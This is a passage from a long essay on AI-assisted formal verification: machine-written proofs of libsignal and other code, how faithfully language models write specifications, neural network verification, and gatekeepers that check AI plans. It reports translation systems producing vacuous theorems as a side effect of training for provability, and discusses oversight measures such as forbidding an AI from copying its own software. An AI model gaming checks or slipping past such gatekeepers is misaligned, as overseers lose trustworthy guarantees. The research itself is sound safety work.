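Three weeks later Google DeepMind published a proof of something harder to state. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved several security properties of libsignal as it runs on AArch64, the instruction set of most phones. Libsignal is the reference library for the encryption protocol that the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp use. One of the properties, forward secrecy, means that somebody who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

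The system divides the work in a way that recalls the gatekeeper in the water tank example:

- An AI agent writes the specifications in Lean, with people guiding it and approving the result.
- A formal description of AArch64 defines what each machine instruction does.
- A team of other agents searches for proofs without human help.
- Lean's core accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification.

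The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust. The trusted part is still three times the length of seL4's entire C code, and a mistake in any line of it could undermine the result. The machine description is reusable, so people should have much less to review in the next project on the same processor.

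The proof covers a small command-line program linked to libsignal but does not cover key generation, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). It also relies on assumptions about the underlying cryptography. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* adds that the proof excludes group chats, the phone apps and side channels, which are clues, such as timing, that a program leaks while it runs.

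To test whether its theorems were strong enough to rule out faulty code, DeepMind's team put two old bugs back in. The agents proved that each broken version violated one of the security theorems. A specification that every program satisfies would have failed this test. Two bugs are a small sample, but few of the older industrial projects published a comparable check.

### How much cheaper proof has become

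| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 239 compiled test programs | One compiled program linked to libsignal |
| What the proof covers | Everything in the kernel's specification | No crashes, memory errors or failed assertions | Selected security properties |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 180 million | About 6.5 million |
| Reported time | 20 person-years | A few weeks | Four weeks |

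Lines of proof are a poor measure of how much human labour AI saves. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines per person-year, and at that rate Anthropic's 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years, but no human team would have written that many. Proofs about machine code are long and repetitive, and an AI agent has little reason to keep them short. The counts are also uncertain. Keles puts the Anthropic project at a billion lines, and the summary of DeepMind's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million" where the paper gives 6.5 million.

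Proving that a library never crashes also establishes much less than proving that a kernel does everything its specification requires. The zlib proof is closer to seL4's because it too covers a full specification, but decompressing a file is a far simpler job than running an operating system.

Working time is a better measure than line count, though calendar weeks are not person-weeks. The AlphaProof Code paper has nine authors. If all nine had worked on it full-time for four weeks, the total would be 36 person-weeks, or less than one person-year. The true figure could be higher, because other people may have helped and some of the groundwork may have been done earlier. This estimate also leaves out the price of running many AI agents at once. Well-known verification researchers worked on both projects, so neither is evidence of what an ordinary programming team could do.

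The best evidence comparing manual and AI-assisted proof on the same task is an estimate. *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from developers of the Monad blockchain, describes a Rocq proof that took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The developers guess that AI agents could now do more than 95% of that work, leaving about one day for a person.

If proving seL4 correct took ten times as long as designing and writing the kernel, it made up about 91% of the total work. A 95% saving would have cut proving to about a third of a much smaller total. The tenfold saving at Rockwell Collins in the 1990s was on one kind of instruction, after the team had built up experience, whereas the newer savings apply to code that the provers had never worked on before.

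### Proofs that have to change with the code

A one-off proof is of limited use for software that changes every week. The seL4 team developed "proof engineering", the practice of structuring proofs so that a change to the code affects as little of the proof as possible. Langley thinks that with enough automation people may need to worry about this much less, because a model can repair or rewrite the proof.

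Some practical evidence supports this. Microsoft's engineers keep rewriting parts of the company's cryptographic library, SymCrypt, to suit particular processors. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof assistant, reported in a June presentation that the proofs adapt to these rewrites. It quoted Son Ho, who works on the verification at Microsoft: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The remark comes from the tool's supporters, who did not report the hours spent, and cryptographic routines are short and have stable specifications. A change like seL4's single-use permissions, which breaks invariants everywhere, would be a much harder test.

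Proving things about compiled programs probably makes maintenance harder. A new version of the compiler can rearrange the machine instructions even if the programmer has changed nothing, and the old proof then no longer applies. Redoing every proof after each compiler release would be impractical for a human team, but whether AI agents could do it depends on the cost of computing.

Concurrent programs are the largest gap. Anthropic's and Leip's proofs both assume a single thread, so they avoid the interference that makes the Owicki-Gries method so laborious. A machine could easily redo the 1,980 interference checks from the earlier example, but it would also have to find new assertions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a model formalise some of the company's software. This led to 16 sets of fixes, some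 for errors that depend on the order of concurrent steps. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, are impressed by this as a way to find bugs but stress that it does not show that the code is correct.

### Whether derivation comes back

Nearly all the large results of 2026 were verifications of existing code. For Signal and the OSS-Fuzz libraries, agents proved properties of the compiler's output.

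AI weakens one of Dijkstra's arguments for derivation, that recovering an invariant from finished code takes too much work. If AI agents can recover the invariants of 239 programs in a few weeks, that work hardly matters. His other argument, that subtly wrong code may have no suitable invariant, has held up better. Claude had to repair some of the libraries before they could be proved correct.

In 2019, Tobias Runge, Ina Schaefer and colleagues introduced CorC, a tool for deriving programs in small steps. The programmer chooses each refinement step, and an automatic verifier immediately checks its conditions. CorC uses no language model. For a set of textbook algorithms, verification took less time in CorC than it did on the finished programs. CorC also exposed errors in some of the specifications that came with the algorithms.

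Refine4LLM, which Yufan Cai and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a language model for the inventive part of deriving a program. The tool applies refinement laws to work out what the next piece of code must achieve, prompts the model to write it, and checks the result with automatic provers. In tests on small benchmark programs, the resulting code was more robust than code that language models wrote on their own.

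The square-root program shows what such a check can catch. The loop body has to keep r² ≤ N < q² true while bringing r and q closer together. Suppose a model proposes r := r + 1. The prover then has to show that (r + 1)² ≤ N whenever the loop is still running. That is false when N = 10, r = 3 and q = 5, because 16 > 10, so the tool rejects the step and the model tries something else. Morgan's students lost time on dead ends like this, but here each one takes a few seconds. The model can also propose the new variable q, which no rule of the calculus could supply.

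AI agents have begun to build larger programs together with their proofs. In one experiment, an agent received the requirements and then, without human help, wrote specifications, code and Rocq proofs for an interpreter of all 47 basic RISC-V instructions. It finished within 30 minutes and produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, which the proof assistant's tools turned into C++. The specifications most need a human reader because the agent wrote them too.

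The security company zkSecurity describes an even more literal version of Dijkstra's programme, in which AI agents write assembly code and its Lean proof together, using no other programming language. The code runs inside systems that publish cryptographic evidence of a computation while hiding its details, so bugs are very hard to trace afterwards. The method comes from a 2013 research paper. The engineer behind the project had wanted to try it for about ten years but had been put off by the labour of writing the proofs.

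The Monad developers followed Dijkstra's order of work before they had any help from agents. They began their proof when the new feature existed only as a document, and modelling it revealed a design error within weeks, before anyone had written the code. Later they proved that the real C++ function matched the model. Verifying the finished program could have found the same error, but they would then have had to rewrite the code.

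So derivation is returning, but mostly machines are doing it. Few people are learning to calculate programs from weakest preconditions, and an agent that writes the code and the proof together may move back and forth between them in ways Dijkstra would have disliked. But his demand that the proof shape the program has survived. That demand makes most sense for new code, a growing share of which is now written by AI.

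### One prediction and one assessment

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. A specialist still had to guide the models then, but he expected full automation within a few years. After that, he thought the main obstacle would be cultural, because people would be slow to notice that the methods had become practical.

In November 2026 Keles wrote that Kleppmann's prediction had already come true. Keles cites a surge of verification startups, Anthropic's project with Theorem, the startup Harmonic's verification of C programs and hardware designs, and public enthusiasm from the people who run the leading AI coding tools. This evidence shows that the industry is paying attention and that a few very well-equipped teams can do remarkable things. Evidence about ordinary companies would need something more like the project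 surveys of the 1990s and 2000s, which counted who was using which technique. Kleppmann was right about the labour of proof, though, and sooner than expected. Less than a year after the prediction, agents were searching for the Signal proofs autonomously.

Keles is more worried about what people now take "verified" to mean. When a proof took years, people assumed that nobody would spend so long on a trivial theorem, and specialists examined the definitions closely. Even then, Keles notes, systems such as seL4 and the compiler CompCert turned out to have bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what those specialists can examine. A person can easily check a bug report, but a theorem about every possible input is only as good as its definitions, which few people can read. Keles would therefore like people to stop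 calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and everything the proof assumes.

This is a serious problem, but it is different from the one that held back seL4's imitators. The labour of writing a proof is no longer a good reason to go without one for sequential code, provided somebody can state the property in terms of what the program itself does. The 20 person-years that seL4 took are therefore weak evidence against guaranteed safe AI. Concurrent systems may still take a lot of work to verify, since the largest projects so far have avoided them. People still have to decide what to prove and check the model, which in Signal's case already meant 26,000 lines for a program that only exchanges messages between two people.

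## Whether a specification can say what people want

Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of numbers and writes the postcondition that no number in the result comes before a smaller one. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The programmer could add that every number in the input must appear in the result, but a program could still turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2, or put an extra 7 at the end. The postcondition has to require each number to appear in the result exactly as often as in the input. Even that may not satisfy someone who sorts customers by surname and expects two customers called Smith to stay in the order they joined.

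Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automatic check exposed the problem. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

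### Square roots and late fees

Textbook derivations started from problems such as finding the whole-number square root. The specification for such a problem is short and never changes, as De Millo and colleagues said of the greatest common divisor. Nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the program, and derivation helps with that.

In business software, writing the code is often easier than deciding what it should do. Suppose a company charges a fee on invoices that customers have not paid after 30 days. The code is a few lines long, but someone has to decide whether the 30 days start when the company sends the invoice or when the customer receives it, whether a part payment stops the count, and what happens if the last day is a holiday. If the managers give large customers 45 days next year, the programmer will have to revise the specification and repeat some of the derivation.

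Very short requests can be ambiguous too. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Technical components raise similar questions. Tolmach and Klaus point out that before proving anything about a queue shared by several processes, a programmer must settle questions such as whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations are atomic.

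The British software engineer Michael Jackson explained that requirements are hard to reduce to statements about a program because people mostly want something to be true in the world, while a program can only read its inputs and set its outputs. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), Pamela Zave and Jackson therefore separated the requirement from the machine's specification and linked them with domain knowledge, meaning facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. Developers have to show that the domain knowledge and the specification together imply the requirement.

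Jackson illustrated this with the software that controls an airliner's reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft after landing:

- Requirement: reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving along the runway.
- Domain knowledge: the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving along the runway, and sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn.
- Specification: the software makes reverse thrust available exactly when it receives pulses.

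The requirement follows from the domain knowledge and the specification. But on a very wet runway the wheels can slide without turning, so the domain knowledge is wrong, and software that meets its specification will prevent the pilots from using reverse thrust when they need it. Proving the code correct would not reveal this. In guaranteed safe AI, the world model takes the place of the domain knowledge and the safety specification that of the requirement, so Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that the framework only moves the problem applies to Jackson's scheme as well.

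### How faithfully language models translate

Language models now write many formal specifications, and several research teams have measured how often these specifications capture the intended meaning. Much of this work concerns autoformalisation, the machine translation of informal statements into formal ones.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems that translate mathematics into Lean preserve mistakes. A language model slightly changed each of 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems to make it false. Other models judged that this had worked for 97.8% of the steps. Eight systems then translated the true and false versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a false step can be proved, it must be wrong, so the researchers can detect the error without a correct translation for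 comparison.

In one case the true step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45. This is right because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The false version had 51 instead of 45. A translation system called Kimina turned it into this theorem:

for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The powers of 3 with natural-number exponents are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. None of them is 5, so the condition can never hold. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so Lean accepts a proof of the theorem even though 51 is wrong. Kimina had correctly made x a real number in the true version. If it had done the same here, x would be about 1.46 and the theorem would be false, as it should be.

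All four systems trained specially for this kind of translation often turned false steps into true theorems. Goedel, the best of them at translating true steps, also made this error most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think the error is a side effect of training systems to produce statements that Lean can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made it much less often. The test cannot catch every error, though. A useless system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

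*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 by having it translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that had compiled but that the judges had rejected, and found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. If every translation the judges accepted was faithful, the agent translated about 63% of the statements faithfully.

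One of its errors shows how hard these are to spot. The original statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's Lean version did not require the matrices to be invertible. Lean's mathematical library gives every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. A mathematician who did not know this convention could read the Lean statement carefully and approve it.

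Lean's error messages made the agent much better, but they also led it to produce more wrong statements that compiled. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected nine. With the error messages, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76.

Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced translations that GPT-5.2 accepted for 83% of the statements, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's own. Two newer models reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and found the translation at fault in only four. In most cases, they found that GPT-5.2 had judged wrongly or that the textbook's statement was faulty. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the new models may have seen the textbooks in training, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it.

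### Specifications of programs

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 581 programming contest problems. For each problem, a model had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The researchers checked these specifications against the contests' official examples and inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, and two other leading models got 51% and 58%.

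Their illustration is a program that searches a sorted list for a number and returns the first position where it occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if it is absent. Each of these specifications is wrong in a different way:

| Mistake in the specification | Example | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before | Excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The proof does not cover lists with repeated numbers |
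| The precondition does not require a sorted list | Allows 3, 2, 3 | A correct binary search fails verification |
| The postcondition does not allow −1 | Searching for 24 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A correct program fails verification |
| The postcondition allows any position where the number occurs | Position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 | A wrong program passes |

The first and last mistakes are more dangerous than the other two because the proof still succeeds. A programmer who makes the second or third will at least notice that the proof fails.

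Writing a specification can also be harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had a single right answer for every input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. It also missed errors in its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

Passing a set of tests does not prove a specification right either. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined 7,081 verified programs whose specifications were written by mostly older models. One program was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. Its postcondition required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but not to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would accept [9]. Only 42.3% of the programs passed three further checks, which looked for conditions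 that are always or never true, wrong results on test cases, and differences from a reference specification. Many of the others failed only because the verifier could not prove their specifications equivalent to the reference, so some of those may be correct. Of the specifications that passed every available test case, the verifier could prove only 63% equivalent to the reference.

Wang and colleagues picked out 61 of the 762 references for closer inspection and judged 36 of them probably defective. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed to match it were equivalent to the repaired version.

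Some specifications state only properties that are true by definition, so verifying them can't reveal an error. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal specification, gives an example in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026). A model had defined a file as importable if it was signed or if the policy allowed unsigned files, and then "verified" that signed files were importable. Wayne found this problem in almost every AI-written specification he looked at and had trouble getting Claude to write subtler properties, but he wondered whether the article would be obsolete within three months.

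### Matching the code and matching the intention

A formal model can also misrepresent code that already exists. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to describe 11 real systems in TLA+, a notation for concurrent and distributed systems, and compared the descriptions with recordings of the systems running. The team's later SIGOPS article, *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, reports that the newest language models wrote nearly perfect TLA+ syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance to the code.

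The models tended to repeat textbook material. When the team asked Claude to describe Etcd, a widely used data store, it reproduced a specification from the research paper on which Etcd is based. In ZooKeeper, another such system, the servers elect a leader, and a server's new vote replaces its old one. A model's description kept both votes, so it allowed situations that the real system can never reach.

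The same team soon closed this gap with Specula, an agent that runs the real code, compares its behaviour with the TLA+ description and repairs the description until the two match. It gets full marks for conformance on the same 11 systems. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Specula* that the agent has found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new.

Specula could improve because running the code shows whether a description is accurate, but it does not show what the developers wanted. For that, the agent reads documents, bug reports and the history of changes, and has to cite evidence for every invariant it proposes. Textbooks require a database to report an entry as committed only when most of its servers have saved it to disk. MongoDB can be set to report it as committed when most servers hold it only in memory, which is faster. Specula found from the history of the code that this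 was deliberate and used a weaker invariant. If the developers had left no record, the program's behaviour would not have shown whether this was deliberate or a mistake.

### No memory errors, no leaks, no harm

These difficulties affect some safety claims much more than others. A program has no memory errors if it reads and writes only memory it has been allocated and has not released. Every term in this definition refers to the program and its machine, and the definition works for any program in the same language. Specialists can therefore review it once, as they could for the no-crash theorems that Claude proved about 123 libraries.

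"No secret leaks" is harder to specify. A common definition compares two runs of a program that receive the same public inputs but different secrets, and requires an observer to see the same outputs in both. Somebody has to list the secrets and decide what the observer can see. The Signal proof, for example, did not cover clues such as timing. The definition is also too strict for many useful programs. If someone types 1234 into a cash machine, the machine accepts it when the right PIN is 1234 and refuses it when the right PIN is 9999. The outputs differ, so the definition forbids every program that checks a PIN. The specification must therefore permit one yes-or-no answer per guess and limit the number of guesses. With three guesses at a random four-digit PIN, a thief succeeds 3 times in 10,000. A bank can decide whether that is acceptable and write the number into the specification.

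"No serious harm to people" is different because people do not agree on what it means. For example, no AI system that recommends medical treatment can meet the requirement that no patient dies. If the requirement is that no patient ends up worse off than without the system, a system that never recommends anything meets it, just as the empty list met the requirement for sorting. Requiring patients to do at least as well on average as they would with a doctor allows the system to kill some patients if it saves enough others. It also requires comparing their results with those of treatment they never received, which nobody can observe directly. If the precondition is that every patient describes every symptom accurately, the precondition may never hold, and then any system satisfies the specification.

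| | No memory errors | No secret leaks | No serious harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the specification describes | The program's use of memory | Inputs, outputs and what an observer can see | People's lives, with and without the system |
| What someone has to decide | Very little for each new program | Which data are secret and how much may leak | What counts as harm, to whom, for how long, and which risks are worth taking |
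| How to look for mistakes in it | Check that it rejects programs with known memory errors | Check that it rejects programs with known leaks | Discuss difficult cases, on which reasonable people may disagree |

*Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda, calls AI agents "only partially specified" and suggests specifications that can include conditions in ordinary language. A developer could then require that an agent's messages never manipulate the reader. But a computer has to decide whether each message is manipulative. If a neural network does that, the proof shows only that the network classified the message as non-manipulative, and the network becomes part of the trusted base, the components that the proof assumes work correctly.

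### Narrower rules and better questions

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have several answers. Ammann, for example, proposes staying in domains where engineers can list the forbidden states, which gives up the claim that the approach works in general.

Another answer is to make the rules stricter than necessary. If the engineers of the water tank are not sure how much water a large fire takes, they can raise the reserve from 10 cubic metres to 20 and pay a little more for electricity. That works because everyone knows that a larger reserve is safer. In medicine, withholding a drug can be as harmful as giving it, so a stricter rule may make the patient less safe.

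Supporters also suggest using several specifications at once and accepting only plans that satisfy all of them. Suppose three teams each write one, and each has a 10% chance of overlooking a certain danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.1%. But if each team also has a 10% chance of forbidding a good plan, the chance that at least one forbids it is 27%. Independence is doubtful if language models write the specifications. Zhang and colleagues warn that agreement between their two judges is not independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

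The most developed answer is to help people discover what they want. Lahiri calls this "intent formalization" and argues that it deserves sustained research funding. Developers can start with a few tests where a request is most ambiguous, and go on to preconditions, postconditions and full proofs where the stakes justify the effort. 3DGen, at the full-proof end of this range, used AI agents to turn English standards documents into formal descriptions of 20 network data formats. Other software then generated verified code from the descriptions.

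TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, requires relatively little effort from the user. It uses a language model to generate several versions of a program and looks for an input on which their outputs differ. The user then decides which output is right. For a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, the user might have to decide whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the versions that keep repeated numbers. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and the programs were short, but most people find it easier to judge an example than a formula.

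The same idea could help with safety. A tool could show the tank's engineers a plan that keeps the level at exactly 10 cubic metres all night, and ask whether they meant to allow it. Lahiri lists seven unsolved problems, including how to handle software with many interacting parts, how to specify a change to an existing program, and how to choose the questions most worth asking. The hardest is how to validate a specification when there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". The user's judgement is not enough to establish that a specification rules out harm, because someone who asks an AI system to write messages that frighten pensioners into sending money will be satisfied with the result. The people at risk never see the specification, and they may disagree about which risks are acceptable.

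For narrow safety claims, the evidence is fairly encouraging. Newer models translate textbook statements much better than older ones. People can review a short rule about memory or water levels and test it by checking that it rejects systems they know to be faulty. A person still needs to read a machine-written specification before anyone relies on it.

There is almost no evidence for general claims, because all of these tests start from something people have already made precise. A contest problem has official answers, a textbook theorem has a settled meaning, and a program can be run. Researchers could not build a similar test for "no serious harm" without first agreeing on the right answers, so even perfect scores on the existing tests would not show that an AI system can specify harm. Developers can still prohibit particular actions, such as transferring more than a set amount of money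 or copying the system's own software to another computer. It may be worth proving that a system obeys each prohibition, but nobody knows how to show that the list is complete.

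## Whether proof can cover trained networks and the physical world

Every line of the derived square-root program has a reason. The test p² ≤ N, for example, came from a calculation, and anyone who alters it can find the proof obligation that no longer holds. A trained neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights that have no such derivation, because an optimisation procedure adjusts them until the network does well on a set of examples. Nobody specifies what a single neuron should do, so a verifier cannot prove small parts correct and then combine the proofs. The companies that tried formal methods in the 1980s and 1990s never had to prove anything about a trained network.

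Usually nobody can fully specify a network either. People train networks to recognise traffic signs because they can't define, pixel by pixel, what a stop sign looks like. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that if we could, we probably wouldn't need the network. Researchers therefore prove partial properties. The one they study most is local robustness, which means that if a network classifies a picture correctly, it also correctly classifies every picture that differs from it by at most a set amount in each pixel.

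### Verifying a network with two neurons

Suppose someone trains a tiny network to run the pump of the water tank. It reads the level L and computes the pumping u from two neurons, p and q:

```
p = max(0, (L − 40)/2)
q = max(0, (L − 60)/2)
u = 10 − p + q
```

At a level of 50, p is 5 and q is 0, so the network sets the pumping rate u to 5 cubic metres an hour. The pump can deliver only 0 to 10, so the property to prove is that u stays in this range for every level from 10 to 100.

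*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes three increasingly precise ways to do this. The one that needs the least computation works out a range for each neuron in turn. Here p lies between 0 and 30 and q between 0 and 20, so u lies between 10 − 30 + 0 = −20 and 10 − 0 + 20 = 30. This range is correct but too wide to be useful, because it allows p to be 30 while q is 0. In fact, p reaches 30 only when the tank is full, and then q is 20.

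A better method bounds each neuron between two straight lines that depend on L, which keeps some of the connection between p and q. The best such lines bound u between about −6.7 and 16.7, which is still too loose.

The verifier then uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again wherever the bounds are too loose. Splitting at the levels where the neurons switch on settles the matter:

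| Level L | p | q | Pumping u | L + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 to 50 |
| 40 to 60 | (L − 40)/2 | 0 | 30 − L/2, which falls from 10 to 0 | 50 to 60 |
| 60 to 100 | (L − 40)/2 | (L − 60)/2 | 0 | 60 to 100 |

The pumping is always between 0 and 10. The last column also shows that the network always satisfies the gatekeeper's condition, 16 ≤ L + u ≤ 102.

Two neurons gave three cases, but 300 neurons that can each be on or off give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most cases early, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. A verifier that never splits the problem into cases is faster, but it often returns "unknown".

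### How far verification has got

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and similar numbers). It was also the largest in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Language models use a design called the transformer, and the two networks in the transformer benchmark have only about 70,000 parameters each. Companies seldom publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K2, which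 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as the image classifier.

The properties are also far from what people want to know about a frontier model. For the large image classifier, they require the answer to stay the same when anywhere from one pixel to all of them change slightly. Some smaller networks have properties closer to a real safety requirement. One set of 45 networks, with 300 neurons each, advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and ten properties describe acceptable advice for given ranges of the five inputs. Early attempts to prove these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes for each.

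In another benchmark, a network with about 4,000 parameters has to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model first turns the question into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks that the small network gives the right answer for every point in a box around the known rewordings. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and the language model is part of the trusted base.

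Proving something about a language model's answers to all possible inputs is much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier which can only run the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of length ten. Claude's no-crash theorems covered far more inputs than that, because a proof about a program can follow the structure of its code and deal with enormous sets of inputs at once. Researchers have not yet found structure in a large language model that would let them do the same.

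AI can help build the verifiers. Researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude write one called vibecheck over two months, and it came second in 2026, settling 3,108 problems. But extra labour helps less here than with program proofs, because the number of cases can still explode as the network grows. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory by 34–39% on some wide networks by dividing the weights between two processors, a useful saving but a small one compared with a factor of 7,000.

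Omohundro replied to the critics that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Neural networks designed this way have so far been much less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained specifically to make robustness easier to prove. Those trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value recognised about 57% of ordinary test pictures, and a verifier could guarantee the right answer for about 35%.

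The verifiers themselves make errors. In 2026 eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another because the two rounded differently, so Hoare's warning about computer arithmetic applies to networks too.

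### Checking each action

A gatekeeper avoids most of these problems by checking what a network proposes instead of the network itself. In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error, researchers call a similar device a shield. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes shields that block unsafe actions during learning and after deployment. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching to each action a short cryptographic proof that it satisfies an agreed policy. Whoever receives the action can check the proof without trusting the AI agent or repeating its computation.

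*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that a gatekeeper accepting only plans with a finite, checkable proof of safety must either reject some safe plans or admit some unsafe ones. The paper's example is the plan "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", which is harmless exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper could run the plan for a million steps without the safe opening, but the safe might still open later.

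This is a weak objection to gatekeepers in practice, because a gatekeeper can reject every plan it cannot prove safe and the AI system can propose another. The tank's plans always end after eight hours, so the difficulty never arises there. The theorem matters more for an AI agent that writes and runs arbitrary programs, because a cautious gatekeeper might reject much of the agent's useful work.

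### Training a certificate

Instead of checking every action as it comes, engineers can look for a certificate that covers all future actions of a controller. One kind is a barrier function, which assigns a number to each state of the system. For some threshold, it must meet three conditions:

- In every starting state, the number is at or below the threshold.
- In every unsafe state, the number is above the threshold.
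- No step takes the system from at or below the threshold to above it.

For the tank, the distance between the water level and 55 is a barrier function with a threshold of 45. Levels below 10 or above 100 are more than 45 away, and every safe starting level is within 45. In the table for the two-neuron network, L + u is between 20 and 100. The town then uses between 2 and 6, so the level an hour later is between 14 and 98, which is at most 43 from 55. The tank therefore stays safe forever in the model, whereas the earlier table of water levels covered only eight hours.

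"The number is at or below the threshold" is an invariant, and the three conditions correspond to the ones Hoare proved for a loop. A Lyapunov function resembles a termination measure. Its value falls as the system moves, which shows that the system settles into a desired state. One benchmark in the competition requires such a proof for a neural network that controls a small drone.

Dijkstra's method required programmers to invent invariants, but engineers can now train a neural network to serve as the certificate and check it with a separate program. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trains tiny networks as termination measures for hardware designs and checks them with a standard solver. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026), Ren and Zhao use a language model to propose barrier functions and report that this is several orders of magnitude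 faster than traditional numerical methods. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the check into the training, so the certificate is correct by construction once the measured error reaches zero. This is close to Dijkstra's idea of using the proof to guide how the program is written.

Certificates can also cover large systems that have helpful structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. The method needs a monotone system, in which raising one quantity never lowers another later on. More cars on one road, for example, must never lead to fewer cars on another. The unsafe states must also be those in which some quantities are too high. Checking a limited number of extreme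 cases is then enough. The method gets its information about the system's behavior by querying a simulator, so the certificate's reliability depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### Models of the physical world

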